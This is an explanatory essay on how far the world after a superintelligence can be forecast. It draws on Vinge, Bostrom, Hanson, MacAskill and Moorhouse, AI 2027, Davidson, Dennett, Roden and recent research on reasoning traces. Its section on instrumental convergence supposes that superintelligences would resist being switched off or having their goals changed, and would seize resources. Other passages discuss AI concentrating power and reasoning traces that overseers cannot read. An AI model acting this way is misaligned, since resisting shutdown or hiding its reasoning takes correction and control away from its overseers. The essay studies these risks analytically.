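The forecaster also has to know the rules. In chess, the rules define checkmate in advance and limit how Deep Blue can achieve it. But nobody has a complete list of what a superintelligence could do in the wider world, where it might exploit some physical effect that people have not discovered.

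Skill must also be able to affect the result. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies any uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom grows as large as a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom, so a superintelligence betting on much later bounces would do no better than anyone else, unless it could control the ball.

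### Physics and economics

People can discover limits on all future technology without knowing what that technology will be. In 1982, for example, two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Some people argue that predictions are pointless because superintelligence will make anything possible that physics allows. Nielsen called this the "Defeatist Hypothesis" and answered that people still have much to learn about what physics allows.

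Physics also supports some conditional forecasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers fusion power stations that produce half as much power as the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Even a superintelligence could not run them on the ground and keep the present climate, though it could move them into space.

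But physical law rules out very few of the outcomes people care about, since democracy and tyranny are both physically possible. Nielsen admitted that his constraints were arguably not the interesting ones, and he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about future institutions.

Economists may be able to say more if many minds compete. Suppose one kind of software mind spends all its income on copying itself and doubles in number every year, while another spends some of its income on other things and grows by 50% a year. If they start out equally common, the first kind is about 315 times as common after twenty years. A forecaster can calculate this without knowing what either kind thinks about. Hal Finney suggested on the Extropians list that Robin Hanson's arguments from selection might provide some of the simple conclusions people could draw about superior minds.

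Trade between machines and people might also be predictable. Anders Sandberg pointed out in the debate that, by the law of comparative advantage, an advanced group can gain from trading even with a much less advanced one. Suppose a machine can write 1,000 programs or repair 100 solar panels in a day, and a person can write one program or repair two panels. The machine gives up ten programs for each panel it repairs, while the person gives up only half a program. Both are better off if the machine writes programs and trades the person five of them for each repair.

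But the law doesn't imply that the person could live on the proceeds. When tractors arrived, horses presumably still had a comparative advantage at some jobs, but farmers got rid of most of them because their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The law also assumes that the stronger side trades instead of taking what it wants.

All these arguments require competitors. Nick Bostrom accepted that economic rationality would make competing agents partly predictable, but suspected that there might be only one agent. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how competition could reward the countries that care least about safety and push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems. They also describe how AI could concentrate almost all power in one country, company or even person. Most of the economic forecasts would then fail.

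### Goals that serve other goals

If nobody knows what a superintelligence wants, the chess inference fails, but a weaker one may still work. In an Arbital thought experiment, people find a giant alien machine with hard metal pipes that keep their shape and superconducting cables that carry electricity efficiently. They could infer that somebody very intelligent had designed it, even if they had no idea what it was for.

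The inference relies on *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to want the same means. One superintelligence might want to catalogue every beetle and another to compose symphonies. Both would need computers and electricity, and each would be unlikely to achieve its goal if somebody switched it off or gave it a different one. A forecaster might therefore expect both to gather resources and protect themselves.

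This tendency has exceptions. A machine whose goal is to design one bridge and then stop has little use for a second power station. Nielsen observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent beings may neither want to run other people's lives nor be able to. But Feynman still needed a salary and somewhere to work, so his example counts only against the idea that every intelligent agent wants unlimited resources.

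We also can't predict from instrumental convergence how or where a superintelligence would get its resources. It might buy electricity, steal it or build its own power stations. Vinge suggested in his 1998 reply that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates are possible. He added that people might still have to deal with second- and third-rate superhumans stuck on Earth.

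### Expansion and the track hypothesis

In 1998, Bostrom expected that a superintelligence would start spreading through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This fits instrumental convergence, since more matter and energy would help achieve almost any open-ended goal.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are reachable, and calculate that sending a one-kilogram probe to each at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute's worth of the Sun's output. The probes would need around 30 billion years to reach most of the galaxies. Those able to send probes might still choose not to. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could agree to send none beyond the solar system for a while, which would make expansion a political decision.

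If civilisations often produced superintelligences, and superintelligences nearly always expanded, one of them would probably have reached us by now. None is known to have done so, which suggests that either few civilisations get that far or something is wrong with this forecast. Vinge once suggested that advanced aliens are too weird for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, and Vinge replied that self-destruction would explain the lack of contact better than a singularity would.

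Bostrom also proposed a way to predict what a superintelligence would do with everything it reached. His *track hypothesis* rests on four steps:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, so they can influence its values.
2. It will not change its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology will let it reshape the world to suit them.
4. For each set of values, some state of the world fulfils them best. The world will settle into that state, which Bostrom calls an *attractor*.

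He thought the only plausible values are those that many of the most influential people will hold when the first superintelligence appears. The future therefore has a fairly small number of "tracks", and once events are on one, they follow it to the end. This is the chess inference applied to the whole world, with an unbeatable player whose goal is known.

Bostrom noted that forecasters might learn little from the hypothesis even if it were true. Someone who knew that the universe would contain as much pleasure as possible would still have to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

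The bigger problem is that even a forecaster who knew exactly what the builders valued would not know what the machine valued. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but he treated this as the result of a serious mistake. Current methods make such a mistake hard to rule out. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the near future, explains that a company can write down principles and train its model to follow them, but can't check whether the training worked. The company can say only that the model seems to be following them so far.

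MacAskill and Moorhouse describe *value lock-in*, a modern relative of the track hypothesis. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so its soldiers and officials would always stay loyal. This strengthens the second step, because it works even if the models would drift from their original values when left alone. But they present lock-in as a danger people could avert, and do not say which values would win.

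### What insects know about people

Finney argued that people might predict some simple things about superintelligences without appreciating the full power of their thoughts. Those who say that people will be to superintelligences as insects are to people usually conclude that people will be helpless. Finney replied that insects have a model of the world, even if they understand nothing, and that the fair test is whether this model works on humans. A butterfly avoids large animals. Some humans do try to catch butterflies, so its model is right about humans in the one respect it covers. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done well for thousands of years by living close to people.

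This refutes the claim that a far inferior mind can predict nothing, but the insects' predictions work only while people leave the relevant parts of the world alone. An insect that avoids large animals can still be killed by insecticide. In the 1870s the Rocky Mountain locust formed some of the largest swarms ever recorded. About thirty years later it was extinct, probably because settlers had ploughed up the valleys where it bred, for reasons that had little to do with locusts.

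An insect's model changes mainly through natural selection, after many insects have died. People have the advantage of being able to think about a new danger before they meet it, but only if they believe that such thinking is worthwhile.

### Does unknowability leave any reason to act?

Bostrom argued that if nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well, because nobody can foresee how present actions will affect it.

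Bostrom's argument shows that the claim of unknowability has an unwelcome consequence, but the claim could still be true. A patient, for example, may have no reason to choose one treatment over another because none of them works. To refute the claim, Bostrom would also need the premise that people have reasons to steer, which a believer in unknowability would deny.

The argument does show that it is inconsistent to call the future unknowable and also recommend precautions to improve it. Vinge came close to doing both. He kept his intuition that superhuman minds are unknowable, but said that speculating about them would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition were slow.

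Someone can consistently hold something like Vinge's view by being unsure whether the claim is true. Suppose they think it 90% likely that the period after a singularity is unknowable. If it is, no precaution has a foreseeable effect on that period, so the case for acting comes entirely from the other 10%. If a precaution has a downside of 1 unit and would bring a benefit of 100 units in a predictable world, its expected benefit is 10 units, so it is still worth taking. Even people who think the claim is probably true should therefore mostly plan as if it were false.

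Sandberg's complaint that the claim stops people asking questions faces the same objection as Bostrom's argument, since a claim can stifle inquiry and still be correct. But the complaint does weaken the case for unknowability in one way, because the lack of good forecasts is little evidence if people have hardly tried to make them. Hanson wrote that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for even attempting such analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them in turn.

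### Is the stock market a singularity too?

Nick Szabo objected that unpredictability is ordinary. If a singularity is a point beyond which we can't predict, he wrote, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather. He asked what was new about an unpredictable future, given how badly futurists had always predicted it.

A commenter replied that people can predict a great deal about markets and weather. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, and extreme movements are more common than a bell curve would suggest. Scientists disagree about how much the climate will warm, but only within a range of zero to five degrees. These predictions are far better than giving every outcome equal odds. After Vinge's singularity, the commenter thought, equal odds would be the best guess about almost everything, including whether humans would still exist,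 unless people intervened to make one outcome more likely.

The reply shows that Szabo's comparison fails, because markets and weather are unpredictable only in their details. But it doesn't show that the world after a singularity would be any less predictable. The real difference is that investors can learn how share prices usually behave from records of many ups and downs, while nobody has records of earlier singularities. Forecasters have to rely on theory instead, and the theories about competition or convergent goals hold only under conditions that may not be met.

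Szabo answered another commenter with examples of changes that had surprised people, such as widespread literacy and the popularity of texting among teenagers. He called these "unpredictably unpredictable, not predictably unpredictable". The claim that all foresight will fail after a certain event is itself a confident forecast, and needs as much evidence as any other.

### Forecasts that somebody could check

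Some recent writers have made forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI will bring a century of technological progress within ten years, starting soon after AI systems match people at research. The forecast assumes that countries do not agree to slow AI down. They measure progress mainly by productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. They take growth of 1.25% a year as normal, which multiplies productivity by about 3.5 in a century. Productivity would have to grow by about 13% a year to increase that much in a decade.

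They also expect an industrial explosion, in which robots build the factories that build more robots. Suppose an automated factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of these factories are making new ones. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. The world economy takes more than twenty years to double. They think growth could eventually become much faster, but don't claim to know how fast.

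*AI 2027* goes further and gives dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario shows roughly the outcome its authors found most likely, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the authors' median dates for human-level AI were later, from 2028 to 2035. The authors were specific so that others could judge years later who had been right.

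| Forecast | What would count against it | When people could check |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by early 2028 | People still do better at many intellectual tasks | 2028 |
| A century of progress in a decade | Productivity grows by only a few per cent a year | About ten years after AI matches human researchers |
| Industry doubles every few years or faster | Factories and energy use keep growing at today's pace | Once robots can do most manual work |
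| Expansion at a substantial fraction of the speed of light | Nobody launches probes long after it becomes easy | No fixed date |
| The world settles into the state its founders' values favour | Values keep changing, or no single set wins | No fixed date |

The last two forecasts are the most ambitious and the hardest to test, because their defenders can always say that the expansion or the settling hasn't begun yet. People can find out that a forecast of human extinction was wrong, but never that it was right. A warning that leads people to change course may also look like a bad forecast even though it was useful.

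*AI 2027* also makes forecasts that people can check sooner. In its scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026 and triples its pace by January 2027. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo wrote a rougher scenario that got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. But good forecasts of the approach to superintelligence are only weak evidence that a forecaster can predict what comes after it. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their account of 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, which they could no longer simply extend once AI was speeding up its own development.

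MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge that they may have missed things. They think that most of the technologies that matter might be ones nobody has imagined yet, and that new ideas are harder to predict than new technologies. They write that if the discoveries of the past century had all arrived between 1925 and 1935, even someone who had tried hard to foresee the main challenges would have missed many of them.

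In 1998 Hanson expected foresight to fail gradually rather than at a sharp horizon. He wrote that the view "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", though he allowed that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to predict. Forecasts in *AI 2027* also become less certain further ahead. It expresses fair confidence about its first two years, but says that events in 2027 might plausibly move up to five times faster or slower than in its scenario. After that it gives two endings from roughly the same premises, one in which the developers race ahead and a more hopeful one in which they slow down.

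## Could intelligence stop being recognisable as intelligence?

A superintelligence might look like something else to human observers, although forecasts about a world run by superintelligence usually assume that people would recognise it. Intelligent machines might also have successors that are no longer intelligent, much as some fish that moved into dark caves had descendants without eyes.

### A mind mistaken for a force of nature

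In his 1998 reply to Nielsen, Vinge suggested that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence, "but just another force of nature". Nielsen had compared superhumans living among people to people living among bacteria. Bacteria encounter a course of antibiotics as a change in the chemistry around them, not as the act of a doctor. Vinge's own example was the Zones in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, regions of the galaxy whose inhabitants treat limits on how fast ships can travel and how intelligent machines can become as part of geography.

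The Polish writer Stanislaw Lem imagined a related case in *Golem XIV* (1981). The American military builds a computer to plan strategy, but the machine loses interest in war and lectures people about humanity and itself. It explains that it has no personality and adopts one to make conversation easier. Eventually it falls silent, and nobody can tell whether it has moved on to a higher kind of thinking or broken down. Lem's characters know that Golem was once intelligent because it talked to them, but Vinge's force of nature might never communicate with people at all.

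### Messages that look like heat

The more efficient a code is, the more its messages look like noise. Suppose a weather station reports one of four kinds of weather each day, and the weather varies at random from day to day.

| Weather | Share of days | Simple code | Efficient code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 00 | 0 |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 01 | 10 |
| Rain | 1/8 | 10 | 110 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 11 | 111 |

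The simple code takes two bits a day, and 69% of them are zeros, so an eavesdropper would soon notice a pattern. The efficient code averages 1.75 bits a day and produces a stream with the same statistics as coin tosses. If any pattern were left, the sender could use it to shorten the message further.

This much goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon in the 1940s. Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, extended it to light and radio waves by asking how much information a sender can transmit with a fixed amount of energy. Their thought experiment works as follows:

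1. The sender has a tube with perfectly reflecting walls and can fill it with any arrangement of photons, the particles of light. Each possible message corresponds to one arrangement.
2. If p is the probability of sending a particular message, the average information per message is −Σ p log p. The sender chooses the probabilities that make this as large as possible for a given average energy.
3. Physicists use the same formula for the entropy of radiation, and they already know which probabilities maximise it. The answer is black-body radiation, the glow of a perfectly absorbing object at a steady temperature.
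4. The sender opens one end of the tube, and the photons stream out towards the receiver with the spectrum of a warm object.

Anyone who didn't know the code couldn't tell the message from natural heat. With one watt of power and a one-square-metre transmitter and receiver placed a metre apart, the beam could carry 1.6 × 10^21 bits per second. By the paper's formula, it would look like the glow of something at about −187 °C.

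Lachmann and colleagues derived a limit but did not show how to reach it. The signal also looks like ordinary heat only if it is beamed at a known receiver that can record exactly where each photon arrives. When the sender doesn't know where the receivers are, the most efficient broadcast has the spectrum a black body would have in one dimension, which is easy to distinguish from ordinary heat. Strangers might therefore notice an efficient broadcast without being able to read it.

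Hutter applies the same idea to a whole society of software minds. They would have reason to compress what they store, so as they became more intelligent, their society might look increasingly like noise from outside. He adds that too much information can cancel itself out. For example, a library of every possible book contains no information, because choosing a book from it takes as much work as writing one. But his argument covers only what the minds store and send. Although a compressed file looks random, the computer that holds it still looks like a machine and uses electricity.

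The astronomer Milan Ćirković recommends searching for such physical traces in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009). The paradox is the absence of any sign of other civilisations. One old answer, from the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, is that they turn into something people would not recognise as a civilisation. Even so, they would probably need energy. If they surrounded a star like the Sun with a shell as wide as the Earth's orbit, the shell would have to give off the star's energy as heat. It would glow at about 120 °C, mostly in the infrared, at wavelengths about fifteen times longer than the star's own. Ćirković thinks astronomers could tell such an object from a normal star unless its builders went to great lengths to hide it. Astronomers would still have to rule out dust, which also glows in the infrared.

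A search for messages depends on having the right idea of what a message is. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), astronomers implicitly use a cybernetic theory of communication, like Shannon's, in which a transmitter sends a signal to a receiver through a noisy channel. The communication scholar Robert Craig has identified six other families of theory.

### Does a mind have to be interpretable?

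Some philosophers doubt that a wholly unrecognisable mind is even a coherent idea. The best-known argument is Donald Davidson's in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. He held that a way of conceiving the world comes with a language, and that speakers of two languages can share it if the languages can be translated into each other. A totally alien way of thinking would then require a language that nobody could translate into ours, and Davidson argued that we can make no good sense of such a language. To treat sounds or radio pulses as language, we need evidence that the speaker is asserting or asking something, and that evidence already gives us a start on translating them. If he is right, nobody could ever discover radically different concepts in others, a consequence drawn in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*.

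Davidson considered an objection that fits self-improving machines well. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. A long enough chain of this kind might connect us to a superintelligence, with each machine understanding the next. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. If the Saturnian seemed to tell us that it was, we should wonder whether we had understood it correctly.

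This answer is too quick, because a translator's understanding can be tested. If one machine repeatedly predicts what a more advanced machine will do, and is nearly always right, we have evidence that it understands something we don't. Davidson's argument works best against someone who claims to have found a wholly alien mind, since whatever convinced them would be a first step in interpreting it. It is weaker against the possibility that such minds exist unnoticed, because it limits only what we could have evidence for. It also covers only total failure of translation. We might learn to translate a machine's requests for electricity and still understand none of its mathematics.

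Daniel Dennett's account of belief does not require language. In *True Believers*, he looks for a position between two views of what it is to have a belief. On one, it is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging. Dennett's method is to work out what something ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. The philosopher David Roden explains in *On Reason and Spectral Machines* that Dennett sees no difference between being richly predictable in this way and really having beliefs and goals.

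Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's example of Martians so good at physics that they can forecast the Dow Jones index's close days ahead by tracking particles, without thinking of anybody as a trader. Dennett holds that they would still miss a real pattern. A trader could place the same order by telephone, by letter or by shouting, and somebody who knew what the trader wanted would expect the order in all three cases. People facing a superintelligence might lack both the Martians' physics and the trader's point of view. If Dennett is right, the pattern in its behaviour would exist even if no human ever spotted it, so people could fail to recognise a real mind.

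Roden thinks there could be agents that neither people nor their own kind could interpret by beliefs and goals. In his 2014 book *Posthuman Life* he described "hyperplastic" agents, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of themselves without losing this ability or ceasing to be agents. If such an agent disliked its unpleasant memories of milk, it could find the connections responsible and cut them. Roden, in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, takes a premise from Donald Davidson, that no strict laws link physical states to beliefs and desires, and builds the following argument on it:

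1. A hyperplastic agent alters its mind by altering its physical structure.
2. Without laws to connect the two, it cannot work out what a physical change will make it believe or want.
3. Ordinary creatures manage with rules of thumb, because their brains stay much the same. A hyperplastic agent cannot rely on these, since a rule that held before an alteration may fail after it.
4. Beliefs and desires are therefore useless for predicting such an agent, whether the agent itself or a person is making the prediction.

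The third step is doubtful. An agent that can change anything about itself need not change everything. If it can't tell what an alteration would make it want, it has a strong reason to leave its goals untouched or to try the alteration on a copy first. It can observe the copy without having laws that predict the alteration's effects, though the copy might later meet a situation that the trial didn't cover.

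Roden also allows that hyperplastic agents could have an agenda, provided they express it in physical terms. Suppose one wants to keep a certain star burning. Observers might learn that whenever something threatens the star, the agent removes the threat, each time by a different method. That would meet most of Dennett's requirements for having a goal.

Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, calls hyperplasticity an ideal limit and accepts that much of it may be impossible in a world like ours. He also raises a problem for his own view. If nobody can recognise hyperplastic beings as agents, then either they are not agents or the word "agent" covers things nobody can apply it to. His best point against Davidson and Dennett is that both explain minds through an interpreter without settling who the interpreter must be. If the interpreter must be human, human limits decide what counts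 as a mind anywhere in the universe. If any being can be the interpreter, a machine might count as a mind because another machine can interpret it, even though people could mistake both for a natural process such as weather.

### Would a performance test settle it?

An observer could ignore how a mind works and measure only what it achieves, as the Legg-Hutter measure does. Suppose somebody multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and broadcasts the product, and a patch of glowing gas flashes back the two primes. A computer can check the answer in an instant, and luck could not explain it. Observers would know that something in the gas could factor large numbers, even if everything else the gas gave off looked like heat.

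The test works only if the goal is chosen beforehand, because any behaviour can be called a success afterwards. A boulder that has rolled down a hill could be said to have achieved the goal of reaching the spot where it stopped. But even with a goal stated in advance, the test can detect only minds that notice the request and care to meet it. Lem's Golem would have failed any test of military strategy that bored it. Passing such a test is therefore strong evidence of intelligence, but failing it is only weak evidence against it.

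Hutter's discussion of rationality supports the emphasis on goals, because he finds it hard, if not impossible, to define rationality without them. A program that produced true statements without ever choosing among them or using them would reason perfectly but not be very intelligent.

Observers who don't know a mind's goal could guess it from the first half of a long record of its behaviour and test the guess on the second half. With the boulder, a guessed goal adds nothing to what the law of gravity already predicts. With a chess program, "it is trying to win" predicts how thousands of later games will end, and takes far fewer words than a list of moves. This turns Dennett's method into a test that things like the boulder can fail. But a superintelligence's goal might be too complicated for people to guess.

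### Right answers and unreadable reasoning

Language models already show that a system can succeed without its working being readable. Many models write out their working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) points out that developers mostly reward a model for reaching the right answer and ignore what the trace says. Such training does little to keep the trace readable, or even correct.

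In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared the kind of written reasoning that helps models with the kind that helps people. They trained four language models on 3,798 questions about events that overlap in time. Each question came with one of four kinds of reasoning: a raw trace from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, a summary of that trace, an explanation written afterwards, or a correct derivation from an algorithm. Raw traces led to the highest accuracy in three of the four models, and the algorithm's derivations were among the least helpful.

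A hundred people, 25 for each kind of working, then rated it on a five-point scale, and they preferred the reverse. For how easily they could follow each step without confusion, they gave the raw traces 3.46 and the algorithm's derivations 4.84. For mental demand, they gave the raw traces 4.65 and the derivations 2.31. But 3.46 is above the middle of the scale, so readers evidently found the raw traces tiring but readable. Bhambri and colleagues also relied on people's own judgement of how well they had understood.

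Other researchers have used problems for which a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained some models on correct steps and others on steps unrelated to the problem they were paired with. Both groups performed about equally well, and the second group did better on unfamiliar kinds of task.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on arithmetic word problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of certain organs in each manatee, and the model has to calculate the number of organs in a marsh.

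| Working in the training data | Correct answers, up to 15 operations | Correct answers, 23 operations | Valid working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 58% | With 68% of the correct answers to the hardest problems |
| About a tenth scrambled | 99.9% | 60% | Never |
| Taken from other problems | 82% | 17% | Never |

Even the models trained only on correct working often gave the right answer with invalid working. On the hardest problems, this was true of 31.6% of their correct answers. More than half of these invalid traces had no mistakes in arithmetic or form, but some step used quantities that the problem didn't call for, which a human reader could easily miss.

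The last row conflicts with Valmeekam's result. Models with irrelevant working did well on short problems, but on the longest ones they scored little better than the 15% or so they would get by always answering zero. So how much the content of the working matters seems to depend on the task.

Puduppully and colleagues warn that an invalid trace doesn't prove that no useful reasoning took place inside the model. Their models were also tiny by the standards of 2026, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the most striking results came from deliberately corrupted training data. But the results do show that a system can succeed without leaving a valid account of how it did so. The researchers could recognise its success because they had the right answers, but someone who found only the scrambled working might have dismissed it as gibberish.

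### Intelligence as a passing adaptation

Intelligence might also disappear. The science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder built his 2002 novel *Permanence* around this idea, and Ćirković, in *Permanence*, an essay named after the novel, examines it as a possible answer to Fermi's paradox. Schroeder's explorers find that species can travel between the stars for millions of years, but that none stays self-aware for its entire history. The explanation has three parts:

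- Natural selection preserves a trait only while it helps its owners survive and reproduce.
- Conscious thought helps with the unforeseen. Once a species has mastered a skill, it can stop thinking about it, as people do with walking. One character expects physics and engineering to go the same way.
- A technological species also needs a working society to maintain its machines. Over millions of years, wars and breakdowns will interrupt that maintenance, and animals that can live without machines will take over. Crocodiles, for example, need only swim and eat.

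In the novel, faster evolution only brings the decline sooner. One ancient civilisation learns what happened to its predecessors and tries to escape the same fate. But over the ages, fitter descendants that don't need tools or records replace it on all its worlds.

Schroeder's characters treat consciousness and intelligence as the same thing. A species that maintains starships without being self-aware might still score well on a performance test, provided it could handle new problems. Intelligence is clearly gone only later, when the descendants live like any other animal.

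Ćirković connects the novel with a 1987 proposal by the palaeontologist David Raup, who speculated that animals on other planets might evolve the ability to communicate by radio. Such animals could keep using radio long after a civilisation would have moved on from it. Astronomers who picked up their signals might think the animals were intelligent, even if they had no more insight than fireflies. A search for intelligence could therefore produce false detections as well as miss real intelligence.

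He also reports the astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov's suggestion that intelligence ends when it has nothing left to work on. If a finite amount of information describes the whole world, a civilisation might eventually process all of it and have no unanswered questions. But mathematics has endless questions even in a finite world, so a civilisation would run out of questions only if it cared solely about physical facts.

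Ćirković himself finds Schroeder's solution flawed. A civilisation that saw the danger could build layers of safeguards, each ready to take over when the others fail, and keep adding new ones. He sees no clear reason why the whole system should ever collapse. This reply works well against separate accidents but is weaker against a slow loss of intelligence, because descendants who no longer understood the safeguards could not repair any of them.

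His 2009 paper adds two objections. Schroeder's argument assumes that evolution will always work as it has so far, though an advanced civilisation might change in other ways. Even if all very old civilisations have died out, some of their largest engineering works should still be visible.

### Could self-improvement breed intelligence out?

While recursive self-improvement continues, it protects intelligence, because machines that lost the ability to design could not build better successors. Intelligence is more likely to be lost once improvement has reached a plateau and the ability to design is no longer worth the resources it uses.

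If software minds compete for computing resources, the ones that seek those resources hardest will spread. Hutter regards the ability to survive and replicate as a key trait of intelligence in such a world, but he admits that intelligence must involve more than this, since bacteria are very good at both and not very intelligent.

Whether competition would favour bacteria-like programs depends on how often they face unfamiliar problems. Suppose two programs start with equal numbers of copies. The lean one uses all its resources to copy itself and doubles every month. The thoughtful one uses a fifth of its resources to prepare for unfamiliar problems, so it takes 1.25 months to double. After 50 months, the lean program has about a thousand times as many copies. If an unfamiliar disaster then destroys all but one in 10,000 of the lean copies and none of the thoughtful ones, the thoughtful program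 has about ten times as many. In this example, thinking is an advantage if such disasters come more often than about once every five and a half years, but in a perfectly stable world competition would eliminate it.

Machines could also lose intelligence if each generation chooses its successor by a fixed set of tests, because abilities outside the tests may decay unnoticed. Suppose each round raises the tested skills by 10% and lowers the others by 5%. After twenty rounds, the tested skills are 6.7 times as strong, and the rest have fallen to 36% of their original level. If designing successors depends on the untested skills, progress will eventually stall, but the test scores may not reveal the problem until then.

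Schroeder's idea that mastery turns into instinct has a small counterpart in chess. Programmers have worked out the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, over 400 trillion of them, and stored the answers in tables. A program that looks up its moves plays these endings perfectly without thought, but it can do nothing else. Replacing thought this way quickly becomes impractical. Chess as a whole has roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions, more than twenty trillion times the number of bits that Lloyd's ultimate one-kilogram computer could hold. Machines would probably still have to think to act well in the wider world.

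Minds beyond a singularity might work in a way that some philosophers would refuse to call thinking. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) imagines descendants of ours who share rich, wordless thoughts directly and no longer need language. They might lose the ability to have any belief or desire that a sentence can express. Donald Davidson argued that there are no beliefs without language, because a believer has to understand that it could be mistaken, and therefore has to be able to credit others with true or false beliefs about the same thing. For a similar reason, he doubted that we can make sense of a dog's thoughts. People say that a dog knows its master is home, but they have no idea how to settle whether it also knows that the president of the bank is home, even if its master is the president of the bank. If Davidson was right, Roden's wordless descendants would have no beliefs,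 even if they outperformed people at every task.
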